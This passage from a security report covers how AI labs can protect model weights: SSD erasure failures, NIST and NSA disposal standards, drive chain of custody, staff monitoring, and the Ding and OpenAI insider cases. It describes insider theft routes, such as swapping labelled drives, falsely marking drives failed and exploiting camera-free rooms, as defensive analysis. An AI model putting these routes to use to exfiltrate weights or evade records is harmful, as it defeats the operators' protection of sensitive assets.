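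In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remained on drives after attempts to erase it. They filled drives with recognizable patterns, tried to erase the data, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200. On one SSD, they found up to 16 leftover copies of the same file.

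Overwriting a whole drive twice usually removed everything, but one drive still had about 1 percent of its data after 20 passes. Every published method the researchers tried for erasing a single file left some of it behind, and a few left more than half. Eight of the 12 drives supported a built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result, and only four of the other seven erased everything reliably. One drive reported success even though all its data was still intact.

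These results are 15 years old and come from a dozen early products, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current drives. None of the 12 supported a command that erases every block, including the spare ones, because the standard for it was still a draft. NVMe, the interface of most current datacenter SSDs, has had a sanitize command for this purpose since 2017. But current SSDs still have the structure that makes overwriting unreliable. The 2025 survey *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* describes software overwriting as ineffective on SSDs and treats encryption as a key alternative.

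Flash chips that an operator throws away can also end up in new products with data still on them. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) examined 614 USB drives sold as new in the low-cost Chinese market and recovered user data from 75 of them, because manufacturers had built the drives with chips from older devices.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The main US standard for sanitization is NIST Special Publication 800-88. Its second revision, which Chandramouli and Hibbard completed in September 2025, replaced an edition from 2014. It grades methods by how skilled an attacker they can stop. The draft from July 2025 defines the grades as follows:

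- Clear replaces the data everywhere that a user can normally reach. This stops someone who plugs the drive into a computer, but someone who removes the chips may still find data.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and may leave the drive usable.
- Destroy gives the same protection as purge, but the drive can never store data again.

The draft assumes that a state could have such a laboratory, so clearing is not enough for a drive that has held readable weights.

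The 2014 edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* included instructions for particular techniques. The new edition keeps detailed guidance only for cryptographic erase, according to NIST's announcement. For everything else, it refers organizations to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard they have approved. IEEE 2883, from 2022, uses the same three grades but calls the last one "destruct". SNIA, a trade association for data storage, lists block erase, cryptographic erase and overwriting as purge techniques.

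The NSA's rules for classified material are stricter. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) applies to the agency and its contractors, who can't rely on an erase command to sanitize an SSD. They have to put the drive through an approved disintegrator or burn it at more than 500°C. An AI company that handles no classified data doesn't have to follow the manual, but can use it as a model for the drives that hold its weights.

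| Method | Suitable media | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with ordinary write commands | Working hard drives | Misses spare and retired areas, especially on SSDs |
| Built-in sanitize command | Working drives that support it | Faulty firmware leaves data behind and reports success |
| Cryptographic erase | Drives that encrypted all data from the start | A copy of the key survives |
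| Degaussing | Conventional hard drives and magnetic tape | Has no effect on flash; may be too weak for newer disks |
| Shredding | Hard drives, preferably after degaussing | Leaves pieces large enough to contain whole flash chips |
| Disintegration | SSDs and other flash | Staff use the wrong machine or a worn one, and the pieces are too big |
| Incineration | Any drive | Few datacenters have a furnace, so drives have to travel |

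### Erase commands and deleted keys

A built-in sanitize command tells the drive's firmware to erase the data, including data in spare blocks that outside software cannot reach. In a block erase, the firmware resets the cells in every block. Staff then check that the drive reported success and look for errors. They have to trust the manufacturer, since a drive with faulty firmware may report success without erasing the data, as one of the drives Wei tested did.

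Cryptographic erase destroys a drive's encryption key instead of erasing its data. If the drive has encrypted everything with that key, the data becomes unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that this typically takes a fraction of a second, while other methods take longer as drives get larger. To read the data, a thief would have to break the encryption or guess the key, and guessing a random 256-bit key is practically impossible.

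The draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase if someone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption. Cryptographic erase also requires destroying every copy of the key, including backups. The drive's own copy can be hard to erase. In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel found that one Samsung model could leave an old, unprotected copy of its key in the flash because wear leveling also applied to the key.

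Whether deleting the encryption key can protect the data on a failed drive depends on where the key is stored. A self-encrypting drive that keeps its key inside can't delete it once the electronics have died. If the server gets the key from a separate key management system, an administrator can delete it there without touching the drive. This works only if each drive has its own key, since deleting a shared key would make thousands of healthy drives unreadable. The administrator must also delete every backup of the key. An administrator who secretly keeps one could still steal the data by working with a technician who takes the drive.

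Separate keys are useful for old checkpoints too. A training run may save several checkpoints a day and delete most of them while the drives stay in use. Deleting those files individually is unreliable on an SSD, but if each checkpoint has its own key, the company can destroy that key without affecting the rest of the drive.

### Magnets, shredders and furnaces

A degausser uses a strong magnetic field to wipe out the magnetic pattern that represents the data on a disk. Flash memory doesn't store data magnetically, and when Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a degausser that the NSA had evaluated for hard drives, all the data survived.

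An AI company may keep old checkpoints on hard drives, which are cheaper per terabyte than SSDs, and NSA warns that the two can look identical at first glance. A technician who degausses an SSD by mistake leaves its data intact but can still produce a normal record showing that the machine completed its cycle. Chandramouli and Hibbard use this example to distinguish verification, checking that the procedure finished properly, from validation, deciding whether it protected the data.

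Degaussing is also becoming less useful for hard drives. The NSA requires staff to bend the disks afterward, and some drives contain flash memory on their circuit boards that needs separate treatment. Drives made after 2020 may use a laser to heat the disk while recording, and the manual approves only incineration above 670°C for those.

Shredders are more popular, partly because anyone can see that they have worked. Ordinary hard-drive shredders cut a drive into strips or chunks. The NIST draft advises against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because data is now stored more densely and the materials are harder. According to Horizon Technology, a company that promotes drive reuse, IEEE 2883 approves only three destruction techniques: incineration, melting and disintegration.

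A disintegrator cuts devices repeatedly until the pieces are tiny. NSA (2020) approves a machine only if it reduces solid-state devices to pieces with no edge longer than 2 millimeters and destroys at least 100 devices in an hour with no more than three jams. The cutting produces toxic dust, so the exhaust air has to pass through a fine filter.

Accelerators don't have to go into the disintegrator if their flash chips are removed or sanitized. Their main memory is a form of DRAM, and under the NSA manual, DRAM counts as sanitized 60 minutes after it loses all power, including from backup batteries. For other memory on the board, the manual advises asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists which memory in a product loses its contents without power.

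### How much a 2 mm fragment could hold

Even 2-millimeter fragments can contain a lot of data. At a 2024 conference, Samsung engineers described a flash chip that stores 28.5 gigabits per square millimeter. At that density, a fragment measuring 2 by 2 millimeters could hold 114 gigabits, or about 14 gigabytes.

Manufacturers also stack chips to save space. A fragment containing slices of 16 stacked chips could hold about 228 gigabytes. That is almost half of a model with one trillion parameters at four bits each, although no drive would store the model's data so close together.

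The same chip stores one terabit, so it is about 6 millimeters wide if square. A hard-drive shredder that produces 20-millimeter pieces could leave it whole, and a thief might then be able to connect it to a reader like the one Wei's team built.

Reading a 2-millimeter fragment would be far harder, because the cuts sever the wiring that connects the cells. A laboratory would have to measure the charge in individual cells, hundreds of layers deep, and then undo the drive's scrambling and error correction. In *Reverse Engineering Flash EEPROM Memories Using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (2016), Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods read data directly from flash cells with an electron microscope, but the memory was much older and coarser than the memory in current SSDs.

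The attacker would also have to find the right fragments. The NSA manual calls for destroying devices in bulk where feasible and mixing the debris. If the company encrypted the data and destroyed the keys, even a perfect reading would yield nothing useful. A 2-millimeter fragment therefore seems very unlikely to expose a model today, but the safety margin will shrink if laboratories get better at reading the chips.

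### How many drives fail

A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If each server has 10 drives and 1 percent of the drives fail each year, the site will have 1,250 failed drives a year, or more than three a day.

Published failure rates suggest that 1 percent is reasonable but perhaps a little high. In *Flash Reliability in Production* (2016), Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant reported that Google replaced 4 to 10 percent of its flash drives over four years, or 1 to 2.5 percent a year. In *A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (2020), Maneas and colleagues found an average rate of 0.22 percent a year among about 1.4 million drives in NetApp storage systems. Rates varied widely between models.

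In the Meta training job that Salpekar and colleagues described, SSDs caused 30 of the 678 interruptions, which works out to about 460 such interruptions a year for 12,500 servers. The number of drive failures is probably higher, because not every failure stops a training job.

Planned retirement produces far more drives. If the company replaces all 125,000 drives every five years, it will retire 25,000 a year, or about 68 a day. Most of them still work, so staff can erase them before removal. Companies also tend to retire drives in large batches, and a contractor may be clearing out a whole hall at once, so a few missing drives are hard to notice.

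At the NSA's minimum speed, a disintegrator would need less than 13 hours a year for the failed drives and 250 hours for the retired ones. A small crew could easily handle both, but keeping track of every drive until it reaches the machine takes more effort.

### From the rack to the disintegrator

RAND's checklist calls for secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking and destruction for decommissioned hardware (RAND gives no detailed procedure). A strict procedure for one failed drive might look like this:

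1. The storage system stops using the drive, and the key management system deletes its key. If the drive still responds, an administrator also sends it a sanitize command.
2. Two technicians remove the drive and scan its serial number. Software compares the number with the one the server last recorded.
3. They drop the drive through a slot into a locked bin in the data hall. Neither of them has a key to the bin.
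4. Two other people collect the bin, check its contents against the list and take it to a disintegrator on the same site.
5. They scan each drive again as they feed it into the machine, watch until it is in pieces, and sign a certificate.
6. Someone outside both teams compares the list of drives that have disappeared from the servers with the list of destroyed drives, and investigates any difference.

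The certificate in the NIST draft records the drive's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result, where and when. But accurate certificates prove only that the drives listed on them were sanitized. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that a company also needs records from when each drive arrived and when it left the place where it was last used. Otherwise, it can't tell whether it has sanitized all of its drives.

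An insider's best opportunity to steal a drive comes between steps 2 and 5, while it is out of the server but still intact. A technician could take it before anyone scans it, and no certificate would appear to be missing because nobody would have started one. Step 6 catches this only if it begins with the servers' own records, because a list that the technicians compiled would leave out the stolen drive.

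A thief could also put a worthless drive of the same model into the bin, with a copy of the stolen drive's label on it. Staff can't read a dead drive's electronic serial number, so they might destroy the substitute and sign that they destroyed the original. Labels that tear when peeled off make this harder, as does photographing each drive when it is removed.

A storage administrator could choose which drive to steal by marking a healthy one as failed. Honest technicians would then remove the drive, which might hold a complete copy of a model, and an accomplice could take it from the bin room. Deleting the key in step 1 protects against all of these thefts, provided that no copy of the key survives. This is a good reason to delete keys before removal instead of waiting for the next destruction day.

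Operators should investigate every missing drive. If 99 percent of 1,250 failed drives match the destruction records, 12 or 13 are still unaccounted for. Most of these may be clerical errors, but routinely tolerating such errors could hide a theft. Frequent collection also leaves fewer drives to steal. A bin holds about 24 failed drives if staff empty it weekly and more than 100 if they empty it monthly.

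### Two people for every destruction

MP-6(7), an enhancement in NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires dual authorization for sanitizing whatever media an organization chooses. It is closer to two-person presence than its name suggests, because NIST's explanation calls for two technically qualified people to carry out the task. Both should know enough to judge whether the method is right for the device, so a guard who only watches someone feed a machine would not qualify.

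NIST's two main reasons for requiring a second person are that this person can catch mistakes, such as degaussing an SSD, and can prevent someone from falsely claiming to have destroyed a drive. The requirement also helps prevent people from destroying the wrong data.

MP-6(7) does not apply until sanitization begins, so it does not protect drives on their way to the disintegrator. An operator can comply fully and still lose drives from an unlocked cart in the corridor. Two people therefore also need to control each handover, or the drive has to stay in a container that neither can open alone.

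Adoption of MP-6(7) is uncertain. NIST's baseline for high-impact federal systems includes tracking and verifying sanitization but not this control, so an organization has to choose to add it. The first SL5 draft has no section on media protection. Thiergart and colleagues limited that draft to measures that need years of preparation, and they plan to build the complete standard on existing government baselines, including FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Level 6.

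The document focuses on long preparation times, so it reasonably leaves out shredders, which a company can buy quickly. But a company that sent encrypted drives between its Weight Enclaves every day would also need clear rules for erasing, reusing and destroying them, which the document does not provide.

### What the large cloud companies do

Microsoft says it securely erases drives that support secure erasure and disintegrates, shreds, pulverizes or incinerates those it can't erase. It keeps records of the destruction. Amazon says it follows the techniques in NIST 800-88 and keeps media that stored customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them.

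Google says authorized staff overwrite a retired drive with zeros and then verify in several steps that it contains no data. If they can't erase a drive, they store it securely until it is crushed and shredded into small pieces. Overwriting can miss an SSD's spare blocks, but Google also encrypts stored data, so anything left there should be unreadable.

All three companies therefore allow both erasure and destruction. Their public descriptions don't include the figures that matter most for insider theft, such as how many drives go missing between the server and the shredder. They also don't give a maximum size for the shredded pieces, so customers can't tell whether a flash chip could survive shredding.

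### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

In September 2022, Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a $35 million penalty over the best-known failure of hardware disposal. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The bank had plenty of money and was legally obliged to protect its customers' data.

According to the SEC, the bank had hired a moving and storage company with no experience in data destruction to decommission thousands of hard drives and servers. The moving company sold thousands of devices to a third party, some with unencrypted customer data still on them, and they eventually appeared on an internet auction site. The bank recovered some of the devices but not the vast majority. The SEC said the bank's failures affected about 15 million customers.

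Morgan Stanley also discovered that 42 servers, which may have held unencrypted customer data, were missing when it checked its records during a separate replacement of office servers. The equipment had supported encryption for years, but nobody had turned it on. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had already fined the bank $60 million in 2020 over its handling of retired hardware. The bank said it had not detected any misuse of the data.

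The contractor had authorized access to the drives, so it did not need to defeat a sanitization method. It could make money by selling the drives, and the bank did not monitor its work properly. The bank could have discovered the problem early by choosing a few serial numbers at random and asking for proof that those drives had been destroyed. The Iron Mountain case, in which devices disappeared during a disposal job, is another reason to destroy drives before they leave the site.

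Morgan Stanley learned about the sales of its drives when a buyer found data on them and contacted the bank. An AI company would be less likely to get such a warning, because a spy who bought a drive with model weights on it would keep quiet.

### Shredding or reuse

Specialists disagree about whether companies should destroy drives that still work. Destroying failed drives is less controversial because nobody can use them again. According to BitRaser's summary of IEEE 2883.1, a set of recommendations from IEEE (2025), destruction is appropriate when a drive doesn't work, when it is obsolete, or when the organization won't accept any risk from reuse. In other cases, the summary says purging should come first.

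BitRaser sells erasure software, so it benefits from this advice. The environmental case for reuse has wider support. SNIA (2022) criticized widespread shredding of hard drives because it prevents reuse of parts and recovery of rare-earth magnets. Horizon Technology cites a projection that the world will produce 82 million tons of electronic waste a year by 2030.

An AI datacenter's drives add little to that weight. If an SSD weighs 150 grams, 25,000 retired drives come to less than four tons a year. Manufacturing replacements has a larger effect. In *The Dirty Secret of SSDs* (2022), Tannu and Nair estimated that producing a gigabyte of flash emits about 0.16 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 32,000 tons for 25,000 eight-terabyte drives. Running 100,000 accelerators on gas power for a year would emit roughly 490,000 tons, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator and 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.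 Reusing every drive could save at most about 7 percent of that amount, and less if the buyers would not otherwise have bought new drives.

The main cost of destroying drives is their lost resale value. If used drives sell for $200 each, the company gives up $5 million a year. Two people working at the disintegrator for 250 hours, at $75 an hour each, add $37,500. These sums are small compared with the value of a leading model, but they may be hard to justify for drives that never held anything sensitive.

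The disagreement is mostly about trust in erase commands. According to a 2023 presentation published by SNIA, customers may destroy a drive because they don't know whether the erasure software has been compromised or whether the technician used it correctly. Independent tests would help, and in 2024 an IEEE working group was exploring a certification program for sanitization (SNIA, 2024).

A company could also test its own drives by erasing a random sample, taking them apart and reading the chips. If 300 drives of one model all pass, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the command fails on fewer than 1 percent of them, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This doesn't work well for encrypted drives, because the data on the chips looks random whether or not the key has been deleted. Wei and colleagues described a method that deletes the key and then erases every block, so that a tester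 can at least confirm that the blocks were erased.

Erasing a drive while it is still in the server protects its data from insiders before anyone can remove the drive, whereas a drive that is only shredded stays readable until it reaches the shredder. But if a site destroys all its drives, its guards can follow a simple rule that no drive leaves. Selling used drives ends that rule, and the outgoing shipments give a thief cover, just as regular courier shipments do.

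For drives that may have held readable weights, the safest policy is to erase them in place and then disintegrate them on site. The NIST draft supports combining methods, such as using cryptographic erase before sending a device to a sanitization facility. Drives from less sensitive systems are better candidates for reuse, preferably inside the company, where they don't have to pass the guards.

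## Monitoring staff and detecting misuse

Monitoring means collecting and comparing records to detect misuse by people whose badges and passwords are valid. For example, a technician who steals a drive may get past the guards, but the server's log still shows when the drive disappeared.

### What operators record

A datacenter produces most of the useful records anyway, for repairs, billing or safety:

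- Cameras show who stood at which door or rack.
- Badge readers and electronic rack locks record which badge opened them and when.
- Work tickets name the machine, the repair and the technician.
- Management systems log the commands that administrators enter.
- Storage systems can log which account read, copied or deleted each file.

Google's monitoring is unusually well documented because prosecutors described it in a criminal case against Linwei Ding, one of its engineers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to services such as Dropbox. It combined badge times and locations, the IP addresses of logins and two-factor authentication records in one database. Automated tools and analysts regularly searched this database for signs of malicious activity.

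Such records are of little use if the people they monitor can edit them. A storage administrator who copies a model could delete the log entry, and a guard could erase an hour of footage. RAND's checklist therefore recommends backing up logs to storage where they can't be changed. Each entry should be copied there within seconds, and server administrators should have no account on it. Analysts should also investigate any gap in the logs, since an insider may find it easier to stop the recording than to alter it afterward.

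### Comparing records that should agree

Misuse is easier to detect when two records contradict each other. A record of a technician opening a rack rarely proves anything by itself, because opening racks is part of the job. But software can check each opening against work tickets and alert an analyst if no ticket covers that rack, technician and hour.

| What the records show | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
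|---|---|---|
| A rack door opened without a ticket | Theft of a drive, or a planted device | An urgent repair, with the ticket filed later |
| A login at a console in the data hall by someone who never badged in | Tailgating, or a stolen password | A colleague held the door |
| A badge used in California and a login from abroad by the same person | A borrowed badge, or a stolen password | A connection routed through another country |
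| A drive missing from a server with no removal on record | Theft | The drive failed and stopped responding |
| An administrator reading far more data than a ticket requires | Copying of weights | A badly described data migration |

Google had an automated version of the third check. When an employee's account connected from one place and their badge opened a door in another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

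These checks depend on accurate records. If the clock in a rack lock is 20 minutes slow, the software will match door openings with the wrong tickets. If a site has 40 repairs a day and technicians forget the ticket for 2 percent of them, the first check in the table will produce about 290 false alarms a year. Managers can reduce that number by requiring a ticket to open the lock, with an emergency override that always alerts somebody.

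Technicians who can write tickets can justify their own visits, so someone else should create the tickets. Cross-checking records is least effective against someone who misuses access during an assigned task, because the records all match. To catch such misuse, companies use software that flags unusual behavior, such as an engineer suddenly reading ten times as many files as before. This software produces more false alarms than checking for missing tickets does.

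### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI datacenters. According to the indictment, he first uploaded confidential files on May 21, 2022. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded these from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him evade immediate detection. Perhaps Google's software recognized the original documents but not new files with the same contents.

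The uploads continued until May 2, 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files at more than 500, and the later version raised it to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese startup, Rongshu, began emailing Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding later founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and did not tell Google about either company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

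Google caught him in two stages. On December 2, 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected the upload, and on December 8 he told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Google did not revoke his network access. Later that month, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 and resigned.

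Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also found footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on December 4, 6 and 8, when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. The last scan was on the day Ding gave the investigator his explanation.

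In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to 11 months and 29 days in prison (Rosen, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

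The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google took 19 months to discover the first uploads, even though it had recorded them.

### Which controls would have stopped Ding

Ding had permission to read information about the datacenters and never needed to enter one, so most of the physical controls would not have affected him.

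| Control | Effect on Ding's thefts |
|---|---|
| Two-person presence, exit searches and drive destruction | None, because he worked on a laptop outside the data hall |
| Bans on USB sticks and phones | None, because the files left over the network |
| Dual authorization for weights | None, because he took documents |
| A cap on outgoing data sized for weights | Probably none, because a thousand documents are tiny compared with a model |
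| A face or fingerprint check at the office door | Would have stopped the false badge scans but not the copying |
| Blocking uploads to personal accounts | Would have closed the route he used |
| A search of his full history after the first alarm | Would probably have exposed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner |

The last row lists the cheapest improvement. Google had detected an upload by Ding, who gave its investigator an innocent explanation. A search of the existing logs could have tested that explanation. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer after the conversation. Since they were already in his personal account, suspending his access to Google's network would not by itself have prevented the download.

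The false badge scans could have exposed Ding. If he had used his account from China on one of those days, the combination should have triggered the Impossible Location Signal. The indictment doesn't say whether the signal was triggered. He may not have logged in on those days, or his connection may have appeared to come from somewhere else.

### How long to keep the records

When Google searched Ding's network history, the first series of uploads was between 241 and 587 days old. Google would have found none of those uploads if it had deleted its network logs after 90 days. The footage of the badge scans was less than four weeks old.

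RAND's checklist calls for computing facilities to keep camera footage and access logs for at least 90 days. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, similarly requires records of entry to sensitive areas to be kept for at least three months, but it requires 12 months for audit logs of computer activity. A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, told federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper, slower storage.

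Video footage takes far more storage than text logs. At 4 megabits per second, 500 cameras produce about 1.9 petabytes in 90 days. If 5,000 people each open 20 doors a day and each entry takes 200 bytes, the badge log grows by only about 7 gigabytes a year. An operator can therefore keep badge, ticket and command records for several years, even if it deletes most footage after three months. Investigators can save the relevant footage separately once they suspect someone.

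### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a hidden recorder. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked there since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news report *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (凤凰网, 2026).

Around September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted (U.S. Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans in that room.

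The room had no camera at the time. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) summarizes the other evidence in the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. He had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff later opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

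OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but that it had evidence he planned to place more recorders. Investigators say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

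It remains unclear whether he was working for anyone. On October 19, a judge ordered him held as a flight risk after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). On November 24, the same judge approved his release on a $1 million bond and said of the government's case, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now." The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense wrongly presumed the investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)).

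If the complaint is accurate, checking visits to the meeting room against its calendar could have raised suspicion before anybody found the recorder. Repeated visits without a booking resemble a rack door opened without a repair ticket. But people walk past meeting rooms all day, so a rule based on corridor cameras would produce many false alarms. A locked door that opens only for invited people would be simpler and would record each attempt to enter.

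### Ideas that leave in a conversation

The recorder was meant to capture spoken information, which controls designed for model weights do little to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines how to protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal them.

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in source code, chat messages, slides and the memories of dozens of researchers. A person can learn some insights from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and an exit search cannot detect what that person heard or saw.

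These ideas can be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who learns a technique that halves the computing needed gains about eight months of average progress.

The specialists consulted considered human spying and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. Many leaks involve no malice. A researcher may say too much at a conference or over dinner, and no log will record it.

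Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalizing information so that few people know a complete insight. They define five security levels for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The third level adds formal data classification and an insider-threat program. The highest two could require isolated rooms, strict vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may reasonably choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights.

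Compartments also make research harder, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The RAND team expects the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights. In a datacenter, technicians and guards rarely need to know how a model works, so the operator can at least keep research discussions, whiteboards and unlocked screens out of the areas where they work.

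### Insider-threat programs and counterintelligence hiring

NIST's control PM-12 calls for an insider-threat program with a response team drawn from several disciplines. In its explanation of the control, NIST emphasizes combining technical records with other information, such as personnel files, because long-running resentment or conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. NIST also advises involving lawyers so that the monitoring stays legal.

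The Ding case illustrates why one team should see all the evidence. By December 26, 2023, security staff knew about an upload from China, the badge system contained false entries, and Ding's manager had received his sudden resignation. Each could have been innocent, but together they would have justified an immediate search of his history.

AI companies are now hiring specialists for this work. Data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, which Reuters compiled and Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported, gives these numbers of people hired for counterintelligence:

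| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most salaries range from $200,000 to $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 hires would cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year, a small sum for a company whose main product fits on one drive. The hiring figures depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, and they count new hires rather than total staff. They are a better measure of how much the companies worry about spies than of how many they catch. A former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma said demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

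Former spies may also help with executives, whom badge logs barely cover. A former FBI operative told Fortune that foreign services may approach executives at conferences, over drinks or through dating apps, and that executives may not listen to warnings about people they trust. An analyst needs a way to report concerns about a senior executive to the board, because the executive may control the analyst's budget.

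### Few insiders and many false alarms

Suppose a company has 5,000 badge holders, 5 of whom are malicious. It runs a detector that catches 80 percent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The detector flags 4 of the 5 insiders, along with about 50 of the 4,995 honest people. Even with an error rate as low as 1 percent, only about 7 percent of the people it flags are malicious.

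The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that the flagged person is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13. That is enough to justify looking at some records, but far too little to accuse or suspend anyone.

Requiring a second warning sign can help a lot:

| Method | Insiders flagged | Honest people flagged | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 4 | 50 | 7% |
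| One detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Two independent detectors that must both raise an alarm | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Two related detectors, where the second also flags a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |

Real detectors are rarely independent. Someone who works nights because of a sick child will log in and badge in at odd hours and meet few colleagues, which may trigger three alarms for one innocent reason. Analysts should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as a missing ticket, instead of counting alarms.

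False alarms also accumulate because the detector runs repeatedly. If each monthly run independently flags 1 percent of honest staff, it will flag about 570 different honest people in a year, more than a tenth of the workforce. If it runs weekly at the same error rate and each false alarm takes two hours to resolve, the company needs almost three full-time analysts for false alarms alone. With that workload, analysts will start closing cases without reading them, much as busy approvers click through requests.

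A sensible procedure starts with steps that don't affect the flagged person. An analyst checks for a ticket, a shift change or a known fault that would explain the alarm, and closes most cases within minutes. If the alarm remains unexplained, a second analyst reviews the person's earlier activity. The company questions the person only after this review, but it can meanwhile delay a risky act, such as a large export, without suspending anyone. Some single events justify faster action. If a drive with readable weights is missing, guards should stop people at the exit immediately and apologize afterward to those who did nothing wrong.

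The figure of 5 insiders is only an example, because nobody knows the real number. If there were only one, about 1.6 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Security staff can measure the detection rate by having colleagues imitate thefts, but these tests don't show how many real insiders there are.

### Privacy law and trust

Monitoring people at work has legal limits. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires employers to give written notice and get a written release before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and to publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans. A site that enrolled 5,000 people without releases could still owe between $5 million and $25 million.

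California's consumer privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. Employers must tell staff what they collect and may keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, which weighs against storing all monitoring data indefinitely. The state also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a company can't secretly put microphones in a data hall to catch conspirators. Employers may not film people in locker rooms or changing rooms without a court order. At a site where staff change into pocketless clothing, a thief could therefore hide a memory card in the changing room, out of sight of the cameras.

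Staff may also stop helping a security team that treats them as suspects, and monitoring depends on this help as well as on software. People at OpenAI found the recorder, whereas the colleague who scanned Ding's badge knew he was away and apparently told nobody until Google asked. Employees who expect a fair hearing are more likely to report a strange request. Companies can protect some of that trust by telling staff what they record, applying the same rules to executives, and keeping the records out of performance reviews. Keeping the exact alarm thresholds secret is easier to justify than hiding the fact that monitoring exists.

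### When a leak is a warning

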